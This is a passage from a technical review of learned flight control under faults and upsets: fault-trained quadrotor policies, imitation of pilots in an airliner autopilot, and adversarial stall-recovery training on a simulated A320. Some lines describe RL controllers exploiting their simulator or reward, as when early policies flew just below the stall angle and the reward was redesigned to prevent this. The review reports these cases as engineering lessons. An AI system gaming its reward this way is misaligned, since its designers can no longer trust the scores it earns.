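The larger share also changes what the policy is optimising. An engineer who wanted the best average over real flights could correct for it by multiplying each flight's reward by *p*/*q*. For a jam this factor is 0.00001/0.2, or one in 20,000, so the jam examples would have almost no effect on what the policy learns, however many there were. Without the correction, training favours a policy that loses up to 0.25 on each healthy flight if it gains 1 on each flight with a jam. Over 100,000 real flights, such a policy could lose about 25,000 units of reward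 and gain one. That may still be worthwhile if the reward understates how much worse it is to lose an aircraft than to fly a metre off course. But the engineer should make that judgement deliberately, and an average score over the training distribution is not a forecast of performance in service.

### One command for two conditions

The loss on healthy flights is hardest to avoid when the policy cannot tell which condition it is in. Suppose the sensors give identical readings in healthy flight and with a weakened elevator, but the right command is 0.5 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. A memoryless policy, which uses only the current readings, has to give the same command *u* in both. If training minimises the squared error and faults make up 20 percent of the examples, it minimises

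0.8 (*u* − 0.5)² + 0.2 (*u* − 0.8)².

The minimum is at *u* = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.56. This command is 0.06 too high in healthy flight and 0.24 too low with the fault. Raising the fault share to 50 percent moves the command to 0.65, which is off by 0.15 in both conditions. More examples or a larger network would not help, because the inputs do not distinguish the two conditions. Reinforcement learning does not average known correct commands, so it may settle on a different compromise, but a memoryless policy must still respond the same way in both conditions.

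A policy with memory can get the missing information from how the aircraft responds to its commands. Suppose the fault leaves the elevator with 62.5 percent of its normal effect, so that a command of 0.8 is needed to do what 0.5 does on a healthy aircraft (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). If the policy commands 0.5, the aircraft responds as a healthy one would to about 0.31. A policy that receives both its last command and the response can learn to correct for the difference. A gust could also cause a single weak response, but a history of many steps can help separate the two, because gusts vary and the fault persists. The first command after the fault will still be wrong, and a policy that hardly moves the elevator will get little evidence about the fault.

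In *MAVEN*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) built this kind of inference into a controller that flies a quadrotor, a helicopter with four rotors, through a series of waypoints. In each simulated fault they reduced the maximum thrust of one randomly chosen rotor, without telling the policy which rotor or by how much. A separate network, the encoder, receives records of recent flight, each containing an observation, the action taken, the reward and the next observation. From each record it estimates a probability distribution over *z*, a hidden description of the aircraft. Multiplying these distributions together gives more weight to the more certain estimates. Zhou and colleagues trained the encoder to predict the next motion and reward, so *z* has to capture how the fault affects both. The policy takes *z* as an additional input.

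They also explain why domain randomisation alone tends to produce cautious policies. A policy that has to work on many different aircraft gives up some of the performance it could achieve on any one of them, and the command of 0.56 is a small example of this.

### The 2021 quadcopter study

Marquis and Farhood avoid the problem of identical readings by giving the policy the six fault numbers. An earlier experiment showed that fault training does not always help, even when the policy has this information. Bernini, Bessa and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Formal Performance Metrics for Quadcopter Attitude Control*, simulated the Crazyflie 2.0, a 28-gram quadcopter. Their policy controlled its rates of roll, pitch and yaw, while a conventional controller held its altitude. The fault capped one motor's command at between 80 and 100 percent of the normal maximum. In their model,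 hovering takes about 72 percent, so the weakened motor could still support its share of the weight and fell short only when the controllers commanded more than its cap.

Bernini and colleagues ran an unusually large search for good controllers, combining four training algorithms, 20 network layouts and three sets of inputs into 240 configurations. They saved each network at 30 points during training and tested every saved version on 100 sequences of commanded rotations. Their platform compared more than 16,000 parameter choices in all. Only nine out of about 5,000 controllers met the full specification.

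They scored the controllers with temporal logic, a formal language for describing how signals should behave over time. The table gives the percentage of targets for which a controller came within 5 percent of the target in half a second, then stayed close to it, and overshot by no more than a tenth of the commanded change. Both learned policies are the best that the soft actor-critic algorithm produced.

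| Controller | Test condition | Reached target | Stayed close | Avoided overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy with healthy training | Healthy | 97.4 | 99.5 | 96.6 |
| Policy with healthy training | Weakened motor | 94.2 | 81.6 | 92.9 |
| Policy with fault training | Healthy | 95.4 | 95.4 | 97.5 |
| Policy with fault training | Weakened motor | 90.9 | 79.0 | 90.5 |
| Better conventional controller | Healthy | 70.5 | 0.5 | 100.0 |
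| Better conventional controller | Weakened motor | 58.2 | 2.9 | 94.0 |

Both policies did far better than the conventional controller at reaching and holding targets. But the fault-trained policy did slightly worse on the fault it had trained on than the policy trained without faults, even though Bernini and colleagues gave it the motor's power limit as an input. Similarly, when tested in wind, the policy trained in gusts of up to 10 metres a second avoided overshoot on 93.0 percent of targets, compared with 98.5 percent for the policy trained in still air.

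Bernini and colleagues left the result for later work to explain, but suggested that healthy training went so well because their simulated flights began from a wide range of speeds and rotations, so the policy had already practised in many of the states that a weak motor causes. Healthy training has some value in fixed-wing simulations too, although Zongo and Li, in *Towards Intelligent Fault-Tolerant Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft*, found a jammed rudder notably difficult for controllers trained only on normal flight.

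They also warned that a policy can overfit to faults, becoming too specialised in the ones it trained on. A weak motor may force the quadcopter to give up some control of yaw to keep control of roll and pitch. Rewards from healthy and faulty flights can then form separate clusters, and a policy that maximises the average of the two may suit neither. In one of their example flights, though, the fault-trained policy returned to its target quickly while the other policy stayed away from it for a long time. The fault-trained policy had learned to compensate for the unwanted rotation that a weak motor causes, but this benefit did not show up in the averages.

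### Changes since 2021

Another explanation for results like these, from Marquis and Farhood, is that different faults can require opposite changes to the same weights, so an update that helps with a stuck rudder may undo what the policy learned about a stuck aileron. Adding the fault numbers to the inputs lets the network distinguish the cases, but they all still share one set of weights.

Their remedy is a hypernetwork, a second network that takes the fault numbers and adjusts the main one. In one version, each layer of the main network computes

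*h*new = tanh( *s* ⊙ (*Wh* + *b*) + *d* ),

where *h* is the layer's input, *W* and *b* are its usual weights, and ⊙ multiplies element by element. The hypernetwork sets the scale *s* and shift *d* for each unit, so a stuck rudder can strengthen some units and weaken others without changing *W*. In simulation these policies were more robust than ones that received the fault numbers as ordinary inputs, especially with rudder failures. This does not prove that conflicting updates caused the quadcopter result, but it does show that the way a network uses information about a fault matters as well as whether it has the information.

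*Reinforcement Learning-based Fault-Tolerant Control for Quadrotor with Online Transformer Adaptation* (2025) used a transformer, a type of network suited to sequences, to infer a simulated quadrotor's condition from recent data as it flew. The method succeeded in 95 percent of tests with actuator faults, compared with 86 percent for earlier adaptation methods.

Researchers now also treat a 20 percent change in thrust as ordinary uncertainty. *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless* (2026), which used a newer quadcopter from the same family, varied motor thrust by up to 20 percent in either direction during training to allow for errors in the model. It also varied the mass by 10 percent and moved the centre of gravity by up to a centimetre. A scaling error affects every command, whereas the 2021 fault affected only large ones. Even so, the comparison suggests that the 2021 study used a fault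 mild enough for a good ordinary policy to handle, which left less room for fault training to help than a more severe fault would.

### A recovery policy without a fault detector

Many fault-tolerant systems detect a fault and then switch to a suitable controller. A slow detector delays recovery when the aircraft has the least time to spare, and a false alarm disturbs a healthy flight. *Learn-to-Recover* (Fei, Tu and colleagues, 2020) uses no detector. Its policy runs continuously alongside ArduPilot, a widely used autopilot, and adds a correction to the command for each of a quadcopter's four motors. Operators can therefore add a fault-trained policy without replacing their existing autopilot.

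Each simulated flight lasted five seconds. In a quarter of them nothing was wrong, so that the policy would learn to leave healthy flight alone. In the rest, the simulator replaced one signal with a random constant for the whole flight. It could fix a motor between 70 and 80 percent throttle, a position reading at up to 1 metre, an attitude reading between 30 and 40 degrees, or a rotation reading at up to 180 degrees a second. Fei and colleagues also varied the mass, motors and other physical properties. The reward was

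*r* = 1 / ( (*f*s + *f*c)² + ε ),

where *f*s grows with errors in position, velocity, attitude and rotation, *f*c grows with the size and speed of the policy's corrections, and ε is a small constant. The second cost gives the policy a reason to do nothing when the autopilot is coping. The simulator computed the reward from the quadcopter's true motion, although the policy and the autopilot received the false reading. Otherwise the policy could have earned a high reward by making the false reading look right.

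This policy has no memory of earlier readings, but it receives position, velocity, attitude, rotation and motor commands together, and a single false value may be inconsistent with the rest. The problem of identical readings is therefore less serious for some sensor faults than for a weakened elevator.

In simulation, Fei and colleagues compared the learned policy with a system that detects faults and with a robust controller, which treats faults as disturbances to resist. With a motor stuck at 80 percent throttle, the typical sideways error was 13 millimetres for the learned policy, about 1 metre for the robust controller and more than 4 metres for the fault-detection system. The policy had learned to keep the quadcopter in position by giving up control of its heading and letting it spin around a nearly constant axis.

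The policy did worse on milder faults. When a motor delivered 90 percent of each command, the learned policy's error was 71 millimetres, compared with 6 for the robust controller and 9 for the detector-based system. It was also the least accurate of the three when the position reading was stuck at zero. An always-on policy can therefore add error where the other methods already work well, even when it can be the best choice for severe faults.

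Fei and colleagues then flew the policy on a real quadcopter, but only with mild faults, because stronger ones could have caused violent movements in their small test area. In one flight, they held a motor at 73 percent throttle for five seconds, close to the 71 percent needed to hover. The quadcopter kept its sideways position but still lost height and control of its heading. In another flight, they held a rotation-rate reading at 90 degrees a second, and the quadcopter stayed upright but drifted. Both flights resembled the simulations, but neither tested the severe faults for which the simulated advantage was greatest.

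### Where simulated preparation loses validity

In *Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, a thesis at Delft University of Technology, Neumark (2025) studied how trained controllers would transfer from simulation to the university's Cessna Citation II. Neumark emulated the transfer without flying the aircraft. The thesis trained pitch controllers on a simplified model of the aircraft at one speed, weight and altitude, then tested them on a more detailed model that simulated the sensors and elevator realistically.

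The tests compared a hand-tuned linear controller with two policies, one with memory and one without. The policy with memory used a long short-term memory layer, which carries information from one step to the next. The table shows the results when the aircraft followed a smoothly varying pitch target. Tracking error is a percentage of the target's average size, and elevator activity is the average speed of the commanded movements. Neumark set limits of 10 percent for tracking error and 0.1 radians a second for elevator activity.

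| Controller | Tracking error, training conditions | Tracking error, detailed model | Elevator activity, detailed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy with memory | 5.9% | 6.9% | 0.067 rad/s |
| Memoryless policy | 6.6% | 8.8% | 0.38 rad/s |
| Linear controller | 4.6% | 71.3% | 0.27 rad/s |

The linear controller was the most accurate under the training conditions but could not stabilise the aircraft in the detailed test, mainly because Neumark had not tuned it for the limit on how fast the elevator could move. Different gains would have helped, so the result is better evidence about the effect of unmodelled equipment than about linear controllers in general. The memoryless policy kept the aircraft on target but reacted to sensor noise as if it were real motion. This would shake the aircraft and wear out its mechanical parts, and the tracking error alone would not reveal it.

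More realistic training did not always produce a better policy. When Neumark included the elevator's speed limit in training, the policy performed poorly. Reinforcement learning explores by trying varied commands, but the elevator moved too slowly to follow them, so much of its range went unexplored. Neumark instead trained without the speed limit and gave the policy the elevator's measured position. Training also left out sensor noise, constant sensor errors and delays, yet the policy with memory stayed within both limits when all of them were present.

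None of the three controllers corrected constant sensor errors, because they had no other information to estimate the true pitch from. The tracking score does not show this failure, since it compares the target with the measured pitch instead of the true pitch. The error here was only about a quarter of a degree. If the error were larger, an engineer would have to score the true motion, as Fei and colleagues did.

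Training was also inconsistent. Neumark trained ten policies with memory, which differed only in their random starting weights, and just four met both limits under the training conditions. Small differences in the 2021 quadcopter study therefore call for caution, since a gap of three percentage points between the best policies could partly reflect luck.

Replacing the simplified aircraft model with the detailed one made little difference by itself, because the Citation's motion is nearly linear in ordinary flight. This supports using simplified simulators for ordinary flight, but the finding may not hold in the unsafe conditions this report covers. Neumark did not test failures, turbulence, or flight near the stall, where the motion is much less linear. The detailed model had been validated against flight data, but such data are a weaker guide to how an aircraft flies with a jammed rudder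 and a large sideslip. Testing in a second simulator also cannot reveal an error that both simulators share. It was also unclear whether the aircraft's computer could run the network with memory fast enough.

### Evidence from flight

Experiments with real vehicles confirm the importance of motors, sensors and timing. *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (2025), on a robot that changes shape in flight, randomised features such as how quickly the motors respond. Without this, the policy failed even in a second simulator. *RAPTOR* (2025), which describes a single policy for many quadrotors, traced much of the difference between simulation and flight to delays in the onboard software. It also found that the policy, trained on thrust-to-weight ratios of up to five, had difficulty with a simulated quadrotor whose ratio was about twelve. When thrust was capped at five times the weight, the policy followed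 its path very well.

*Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a policy in simulation to recover a quadrotor from an upset, meaning that it is upside down or tumbling. The real quadrotor, whose rotors can push in either direction, returned to a stable hover from various starting attitudes. Tests also included wind, an added payload and outdoor flights. Real flights differed from simulation most in how far the quadrotor drifted, mainly because the sensor that measures motion from images of the ground could become very unreliable. The space needed to recover can therefore differ from what a simulation predicts, even if the simulation reproduces the fall well.

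Zhou and colleagues report the strongest of these flight results for a policy trained on faults. After less than an hour of training on thousands of parallel simulations, their policy flew a real quadrotor through waypoints at high speed with one rotor's thrust reduced by as much as 70 percent. It adjusted to the loss during the flight, with no further training on the real vehicle. This fault is much more severe than the 20 percent power limit of 2021, but it is still a partial loss, on a small vehicle with nobody on board.

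Learned control is one of several approaches to complete rotor failure. *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments* (2025) combined a fault detector with a controller that repeatedly plans ahead using a mathematical model, and flew a quadrotor with a failed rotor through cluttered rooms and forests. *Fault Tolerant Control of a Quadcopter using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a learned policy to handle the loss of a propeller but left hardware tests to future work. Caltech's *Virtual Sensors Help Aerial Vehicles Stay Aloft When Rotors Fail* describes a system that combines learning with fault detection. Its network is first trained on real flight data, then estimates in flight how well each rotor is working from the vehicle's attitude and position. Training on real data avoids some of a simulator's errors but requires collecting that data in flight.

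There is less evidence of this kind for fixed-wing aircraft. Marquis and Farhood tested their fault-trained policies only in simulation, and *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025), which trained a policy against an opponent that chose difficult conditions, also left flight tests for later. But faults can be tested in flight without breaking an aircraft. The engineers Buschbacher and Maliska report that NASA injected the failures in its 2006 F-15 flights through the flight control system. A team with a fault-trained policy could similarly use software to hold a healthy rudder at a chosen angle, starting with small deflections and letting a safety pilot release it.

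## Learning emergency flying from human pilots

In imitation learning, a pilot flies an emergency such as an engine failure in a simulator, and the controller learns to copy the pilot's response. Engineers do not have to design a reward, as they would for reinforcement learning, which has to discover the right response itself. *Learning to Fly (Behavioural Cloning)* describes an earlier imitation learning project at the University of New South Wales, in which learning programs turned logs of pilots' simulated flights into autopilot rules.

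In *Autonomous flight cycles and extreme landings of airliners*, Baomar and Bentley (2021) describe the Intelligent Autopilot System they developed at University College London. The loss of an Air France airliner in 2009 inspired the project, according to 2allmix's *Flight response* (2016), a blog's copy of a press article. Ice had formed in the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot switched itself off, as its designers intended. The crew kept the nose too high, and the aircraft lost speed and lift and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Baomar thought that an autopilot trained on pilots' handling of emergencies might have to give up control less often.

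### A network for each task

The 2021 version of the system has 22 small networks, each with one hidden layer. Many work in pairs. On the approach to a runway, one network takes the angle between the aircraft and the runway's centreline and outputs the bank angle that would bring the aircraft back to the centreline. A second network takes the difference between that bank angle and the current one and outputs a command for the ailerons. Other pairs handle pitch, altitude, speed and the glideslope (the descent path to the runway). The system receives new readings and sends new commands ten times a second.

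A conventional program called the flight manager chooses which networks to use. It works out the phase of flight from the aircraft's speed, altitude and distance to the next waypoint, then activates the networks for that phase. A network trained for an engine fire has no effect until the flight manager selects it, so engineers still have to list the emergencies in advance and give the program a way to recognise each one.

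Training reduces *E*, the average squared difference between a network's output and the recorded value. At each step, every weight *w* changes by

Δ*w*(*t*) = −0.1 ∂*E*/∂*w* + 0.9 Δ*w*(*t* − 1).

The first term moves the weight in the direction that reduces the error, and the second carries over most of the previous change, so the weight changes more smoothly. Baomar and Bentley aimed for an error below 0.01. An error of 0.01 means that a typical output, on a scale from −1 to 1, is off by about 0.1.

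In *Getting smart*, an article in the aviation safety magazine Flight Safety Australia, Baomar defended the use of many small networks. He argued that a regulator can trace how a small network learned one task from a small set of examples, whereas a single large network would be a black box. Toby Walsh, a professor of artificial intelligence, told the magazine that researchers had no way to verify that a learning system had trained on the right data, "certainly nothing you could put in the cockpit of a Boeing".

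Small networks can also behave unexpectedly in flight. In the 2021 tests, the aircraft oscillated when holding an altitude or a climb rate. Baomar and Bentley suspected that using one network for both tasks caused this, and left separate networks for later work.

### Who demonstrated the emergencies

Baomar told Flight Safety Australia that the system, then flying a simulated Boeing 777, had been trained for severe weather, engine failure or fire, emergency landings and turning back. 2allmix reports that the 2016 version, which had only ten networks, recovered from a loss of engine power, extreme turbulence and blinding hail in a laboratory demonstration, and could fly simulated airliners and fighters after training on a light aircraft. Baomar also said that the system would keep the nose low enough to avoid a stall if it lost its speed data, and that a newer version would look for speed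 data from other sources, such as GPS. GPS measures speed over the ground, which in a 50-knot headwind is 50 knots less than the airspeed, so the system would also need an estimate of the wind. Neither article gives success rates for these emergencies.

Baomar and Bentley state that the training data for all versions before 2021 came from Baomar himself, who had no piloting experience, although the magazine described the system as mimicking skilled pilots. The emergency networks date from that earlier work, so they learned from an engineer's idea of how to handle an engine failure. The quality of the teacher affected even routine flying. The earlier system held its altitude with the throttle, while the 2021 version, with new networks and a professional pilot's data, correctly used the elevator trim.

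The pilot, Khalid Al Hashmi, was an Oman Air captain with more than 9,000 flying hours. He gave one demonstration, a flight from London Heathrow to Birmingham in a Boeing 787 in the X-Plane simulator. He flew the take-off and roughly the last 1,500 feet of the descent by hand and used the aircraft's own autopilot in between, so most of the recording shows how a conventional autopilot moves the controls.

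### Landing in winds that nobody demonstrated

The captain landed in calm weather, and Baomar and Bentley describe no demonstration in strong wind. Their 2021 experiments also did not repeat the earlier engine failures and fires. The experiments therefore test how well a system that imitates ordinary flying copes with harsher weather.

In ordinary flight it did well on average. Its pitch angle during take-off averaged 15.24 degrees, compared with the captain's 15.17, and its average altitude was within a foot of each target. When set to climb at 2,500 feet a minute, it averaged 2,519, while the 787's standard autopilot averaged 2,347. But because of the oscillations, its climb rate had a standard deviation of about 113 feet a minute, compared with 63 for the autopilot.

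In the extreme landings, the wind blew at 50 knots with gusts of up to 70, and a wind-shear setting of 70 degrees varied its direction. An attempt succeeded if the aircraft stayed within 0.05 degrees of the runway's centreline.

| Conditions | Stage | 2021 system | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswind at 90 degrees, strong turbulence | Final approach | 10 of 10 | Earlier version: 4 of 10. Standard autopilot: disengaged every time |
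| Wind from 360 degrees, minor turbulence | Final approach | 20 of 20 | Standard autopilot: 5 of 20 |
| Wind from 360 degrees, minor turbulence, wet runway | After touchdown | 10 of 10 | Standard autopilot: 2 of 10 |

Baomar and Bentley conclude that their system can land in conditions beyond the capabilities of modern autopilots and even experienced pilots. The comparison with the autopilot is uneven because the wind was far outside what the autopilot is designed for. The captain gave 38 knots as an example of the crosswind limit for human pilots and said the limit for autopilots is lower. No human pilot flew the extreme landings, so the comparison with people relies on the captain's opinion. He agreed that the system exceeded current limits but rated it "intermediate" as a pilot and said it needed more training on malfunctions. He had also taught the system and co-founded the company that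 supplied the training.

Ten successes are also weak evidence of reliability. A system that succeeded only 74 percent of the time would still score ten out of ten about one time in twenty. The score measures only the aircraft's position relative to the centreline, not the strain on its wheels at touchdown. At a landing speed of 150 knots, an aircraft in a steady 50-knot crosswind has to point its nose nearly 20 degrees into the wind to fly straight along the runway. Unless it straightens just before touchdown, its wheels hit the ground partly sideways.

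The standard autopilot arguably followed the glideslope better. In the 360-degree wind, the learned system's descent angle averaged 3.03 degrees and the autopilot's averaged 2.93, against a target of 3. Baomar and Bentley judge their system better on this basis, but its angle had a variance of 0.07, compared with 0.02 for the autopilot. Combining the average error with the variance gives a typical deviation from the target of √(0.03² + 0.07), or 0.27 degrees, for the learned system and √(0.07² + 0.02), or 0.16 degrees, for the autopilot.

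### How small errors accumulate

The main weakness of imitation is that the recordings cover only the states the pilot reached. A good pilot stays close to the right path, so the data contain few examples of returning to it from far away. When the network makes a small error, the aircraft moves slightly off the pilot's path. The network has fewer examples from there, so its next error tends to be larger, and eventually the aircraft may reach a state unlike anything in the recordings. *Reinforcement Learning based Air Combat Maneuver Generation* (2022) traces the problem to supervised learning's assumption that the examples are independent of one another, which fails in flight because each command helps determine the next state.

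Suppose a policy makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 steps while it is on the pilot's path. A two-minute approach at ten steps a second has 1,200 steps. If the policy recovered immediately from each mistake, it would average 0.12 bad steps per approach. If its first mistake instead made every later step bad too, the average would be about 70. For an error rate ε and *T* steps, the average is roughly ε*T* in the first case and ε*T*²/2 in the second, as long as mistakes are rare. A low training error is little help in telling which case applies, because it is measured only on states in the recordings.

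The extreme landings are Baomar and Bentley's best evidence that their system can recover from states outside its demonstration. It can probably do this because the networks' inputs are mostly differences from a target. When a gust pushes the aircraft off the centreline, the network receives a larger version of an error the captain corrected in calm air, and banking back towards the centreline is right in both cases.

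This helps much less when an emergency reverses the correct response. If an aircraft stalls and sinks below its target altitude, the altitude networks receive the same kind of input as in an ordinary loss of height, so they would command a climb. Raising the nose would deepen the stall, as it did for the Air France crew. To prevent this, the flight manager would have to detect the stall and switch to other networks.

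A report for NASA, *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018), briefly evaluated the system. According to Baomar and Bentley, the report approved of dividing the work among small components but stressed that an intelligent controller must not behave unexpectedly. They replied that their training data contain patterns that "guarantee the elimination of unexpected behaviour". Training data cannot guarantee this for states they do not include, and the oscillations in Baomar and Bentley's own tests are a counterexample.

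### Teaching the policy to recover

A better remedy is to collect examples in the states that the policy itself reaches. In DAgger (dataset aggregation), the policy flies, and an expert supplies the command they would have given in each state. The algorithm adds these pairs to the training data, retrains the policy and repeats. This is awkward for a human expert, who has to keep giving the right commands while the aircraft follows the policy's. *Vision-based Navigation of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Orchards* (2025), which notes that plain imitation often fails in practice, instead trained a drone on the expert's interventions.

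A few human recordings can also be used to build a computer expert that generates more training data. In *An Integrated Imitation and Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Robust Agile Aircraft Control*, Goktas Sever, Demir and colleagues (2024) started with a small set of aerobatic manoeuvres flown by pilots for Turkish Aerospace Industries. They extracted the aircraft's rotation rates from the recordings and had a conventional controller reproduce them on a simulated F-16. They ran 56 of these simulations at various speeds and altitudes, which produced 39,480 training samples. They then used a version of DAgger that selects the most suitable examples, so that the policy could recover from states missing from the original data. With one more pilot demonstration, they transferred the policy to a different aircraft model. Their goal was to replace scarce test pilots in simulator studies of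 new aircraft, but a similar approach might generate more training data from a few recordings of an emergency.

*FalconWing* (2025) used an automated expert from the start to teach a very light fixed-wing aircraft to land using camera images. The expert was a conventional controller with access to the simulated aircraft's exact state. During training, the researchers added random noise to the expert's commands, which pushed the aircraft slightly off course, but recorded the commands without the noise. The data therefore included many small recoveries. The noise was mild enough that the aircraft could still land, so the method helps less with large upsets.

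### Imitation in 2025 and 2026

Learning from human demonstrations has become a leading method for other robots but not for aircraft, according to *HyperDrone* (2026). Researchers more often train quadrotors to imitate automated expert controllers that have information the final policy will lack.

Such experts can teach difficult flying from very few demonstrations. *Aerobatic maneuvers in insect-scale flapping-wing aerial robots* (2025) trained networks to copy a controller that plans ahead and allows for disturbances. At each step of the first demonstration, the researchers generated another 100 to 200 examples of what the expert would do in similar states. They typically collected ten further demonstrations, but the policies saved after three to six flew best on the real robot. The 787 system also needed few demonstrations, but this expert could show what to do in states it had not visited,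 which a recording of a pilot cannot do.

*PILOT* (2026) trained a network to imitate a planning controller that avoids obstacles. On a simulated fixed-wing aircraft, with a separate controller holding the altitude, the network succeeded in every test among sparse or moderately spaced obstacles and in 98 percent of tests among dense ones. It needed far less computing time than the planning controller, which helps when an aircraft has to react quickly. It matched the planning controller's success rate but flew closer to the obstacles in the sparse and moderate tests, leaving a smaller safety margin.

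*Aero-VPA* (2026) describes another kind of imitation error, in which a policy that can see its previous command learns to repeat it. Most commands in a recording resemble the one before, so copying produces a low training error. When an engine fails, the pilot's commands have to change abruptly, but few recorded steps show that change. A history of commands can help a policy infer that its elevator has weakened, but under imitation it can also teach the policy to keep repeating its commands. Withholding the last command from the drone policy in *Aero-VPA* did not fix the problem, because the policy began to rely on its measured velocity instead. *Aero-VPA* also tested giving more weight to the moments when the action changes. During training, a planner labelled every state the policy visited and took over when a safety check required it.

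Human demonstrations can still give reinforcement learning a useful start. In *A highly maneuverable flying squirrel drone with controllable foldable wings* (2025), a pilot tried to open the drone's wings just after it finished accelerating, to help it brake. The pilot opened them too early in all nine demonstrations, and a policy trained on the recordings did the same. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a second policy that corrected the first, and the combined policy learned to open the wings later. A recording of a pilot handling an engine failure could be a similar starting point, with training on simulated faults to correct the pilot's mistakes, but none of these recent projects tried this.

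## Training for stalls and spins

*An Aircraft Upset Recovery System with Reinforcement Learning* (Demir, Cilan and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier project that trained a policy to copy pilots' recorded stall recoveries, then improved it with reinforcement learning. Pilots' examples help because several control movements that work in ordinary flight make a stall worse.

### Why ordinary control responses fail

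The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airplane Flying Handbook* defines an upset as an aircraft unintentionally pitching more than 25 degrees nose up or 10 degrees nose down, banking more than 45 degrees, or flying at a speed unsuited to the conditions. This definition includes stalls under unsuitable speeds, but they depend directly on angle of attack and only indirectly on speed. In a pull-up that makes the wing carry *n* times the aircraft's weight, the stall speed rises by a factor of √*n*. An airliner that stalls at 185 knots in level flight would stall at about 262 knots in a 2 g pull-up, so a controller that monitors only airspeed could miss the stall.

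Raising the nose normally increases lift. Past the critical angle, the air stops following the upper surface of the wing, and raising the nose further reduces lift and adds drag.

The wings also stop resisting roll. If an aircraft rolls at *p* radians a second, a point on the falling wing at distance *y* from the fuselage moves down at speed *py*. At airspeed *V*, this increases the angle of attack there by about

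Δα = *py* / *V*.

At 60 metres a second, a roll of half a radian a second adds 2.4 degrees to the angle of attack at a point 5 metres out on the falling wing and subtracts 2.4 degrees at the same point on the rising wing. In ordinary flight, the larger angle gives the falling wing more lift, which slows the roll, but in a stall it reduces that wing's lift and the roll speeds up. Ailerons may not stop this, because lowering the aileron to increase lift on the falling wing, which is already stalled, can deepen the stall.

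The falling wing also has more drag, which swings the nose towards it. This motion is called yaw, and a spin needs both stall and yaw, according to *Spin Avoidance and Recovery*, a booklet from New Zealand's Civil Aviation Authority. *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Design for Aircraft Recovery from Loss-of-Control Scenario* (Sayyed, Konar and Sinha, 2026) describes a spin as a limit cycle, a repeating motion that an aircraft settles into and stays in. In a flat spin, the aircraft turns with its nose near the horizon, and the elevator has little effect.

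The rotation itself helps to hold the nose up. The equation for the pitch rate *q* includes the term

d*q*/d*t* = (*I*z − *I*x) *pr* / *I*y + …,

where *p* and *r* are the rates of roll and yaw, and *I*x, *I*y and *I*z measure the aircraft's resistance to rolling, pitching and yawing. For a fairly flat object such as an aircraft, (*I*z − *I*x)/*I*y is close to 1. The spin that Sayyed and colleagues simulated starts with *p* at −0.62 and *r* at −1.46 radians a second. This term alone would then increase the nose-up pitch rate by about 52 degrees a second, every second. The elevator has much less to overcome once the rotation slows.

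Pilots learn to recover from a spin by countering the rotation before reducing the angle of attack. Air & Space's *The Spin Debate* gives the sequence as PARE: the pilot closes the throttle (power), centres the ailerons, applies full rudder against the spin, then pushes the elevator control forward. The magazine adds that no method works for every aeroplane in every situation.

For a stall without a spin, the FAA's *Stall Prevention and Recovery Training* (2017) gives priority to reducing the angle of attack. The pilot disconnects the autopilot, lowers the nose until the signs of a stall disappear, levels the wings and only then adjusts the thrust. Twin & Turbine magazine explains that lowering the nose first makes the ailerons effective again. Adding thrust too early can be harmful because engines mounted under the wings push the nose up at low speed. At high altitude, the aircraft will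 probably lose several thousand feet during recovery, and the FAA tells examiners not to fail a pilot for exceeding a preset loss of altitude. By these standards, a policy that lowers its angle of attack quickly but regains altitude late is better than one that does the reverse.

### Two ways into an upset

A policy that learns to avoid stalls soon stops meeting them in training, so it gets little practice at recovery. One remedy is to start simulated flights with the aircraft already stalled or spinning, so that the simulator draws the starting state as part of the condition. Engineers can then give the policy as much practice as they want, but they have to choose the possible starting states, and may include some that no aircraft could reach or leave out some that aircraft do reach.

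The other remedy is an adversary, a second policy that learns to push the aircraft into trouble. In the simplest version, training looks for

max over π of min over η of *J*(π, η),

where π is the controller, η is the adversary and *J* is the controller's expected reward. The two take turns to learn. Every upset develops from earlier flight, so it is at least reachable in the simulator, and the adversary keeps looking for weaknesses as the controller improves. But an adversary can create only the upsets that its own controls allow. If it is too strong early on, the controller may fail so often that it learns little.

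### The Angel and the Gremlin

In *Enhanced Safety Through AI* (2024), Koopman and Zammit-Mangion tested a controller called the Angel against an adversary called the Gremlin on a simulated Airbus A320. The Gremlin added an error of up to 10 degrees in either direction to the angle-of-attack reading. The Angel, whose network had a memory layer, received the false reading along with measurements such as altitude, speed, attitude and weight, and commanded the elevator and thrust. A false reading is a realistic threat to an airliner with stall-protection software. The FAA notes that stall accidents in such aircraft typically happen after the protection has failed.

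Most of the Angel's reward came from being close to a target altitude and airspeed. It earned a little more for keeping its vertical speed, vertical acceleration and angle of attack within limits, and for avoiding large changes in its commands. Koopman and Zammit-Mangion added the angle-of-attack term after early Angels exploited the simulator by flying just below the critical angle. The Gremlin earned a reward only when the aircraft stalled, defined as the angle of attack exceeding 15 degrees while the lift coefficient was falling. It gained nothing by making the Angel miss its targets without stalling, so the training was not the pure contest in the formula above.

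Training flights began in steady flight at 15,000 to 35,000 feet. Each training step used 256 flights of two minutes, or about eight and a half hours of simulated flying. The Angel that trained alone quickly stopped exceeding an angle of attack of 15 degrees. When the Gremlin joined an Angel that had trained alone for 80 steps, high angles of attack became common again, and the Angel needed around 150 steps to overcome the Gremlin.

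Koopman and Zammit-Mangion tested stall recovery by stalling the aircraft at four altitudes between 20,000 and 32,000 feet. The Angel had to return to its starting altitude and fly 41 knots faster than at the start. It succeeded if it came within 200 feet of that altitude and about 12 knots of that airspeed. Each cell in the table gives the result for the Angel trained alone, then for the Angel trained with the Gremlin.

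| Error in the reading | Seconds above 15 degrees | Reached altitude | Reached airspeed | Greatest altitude loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 / 10.23 | 32% / 82% | 100% / 90% | 1,364 / 1,387 ft |
| Random, fixed | 0.48 / 9.92 | 16% / 76% | 87% / 89% | 1,644 / 1,357 ft |
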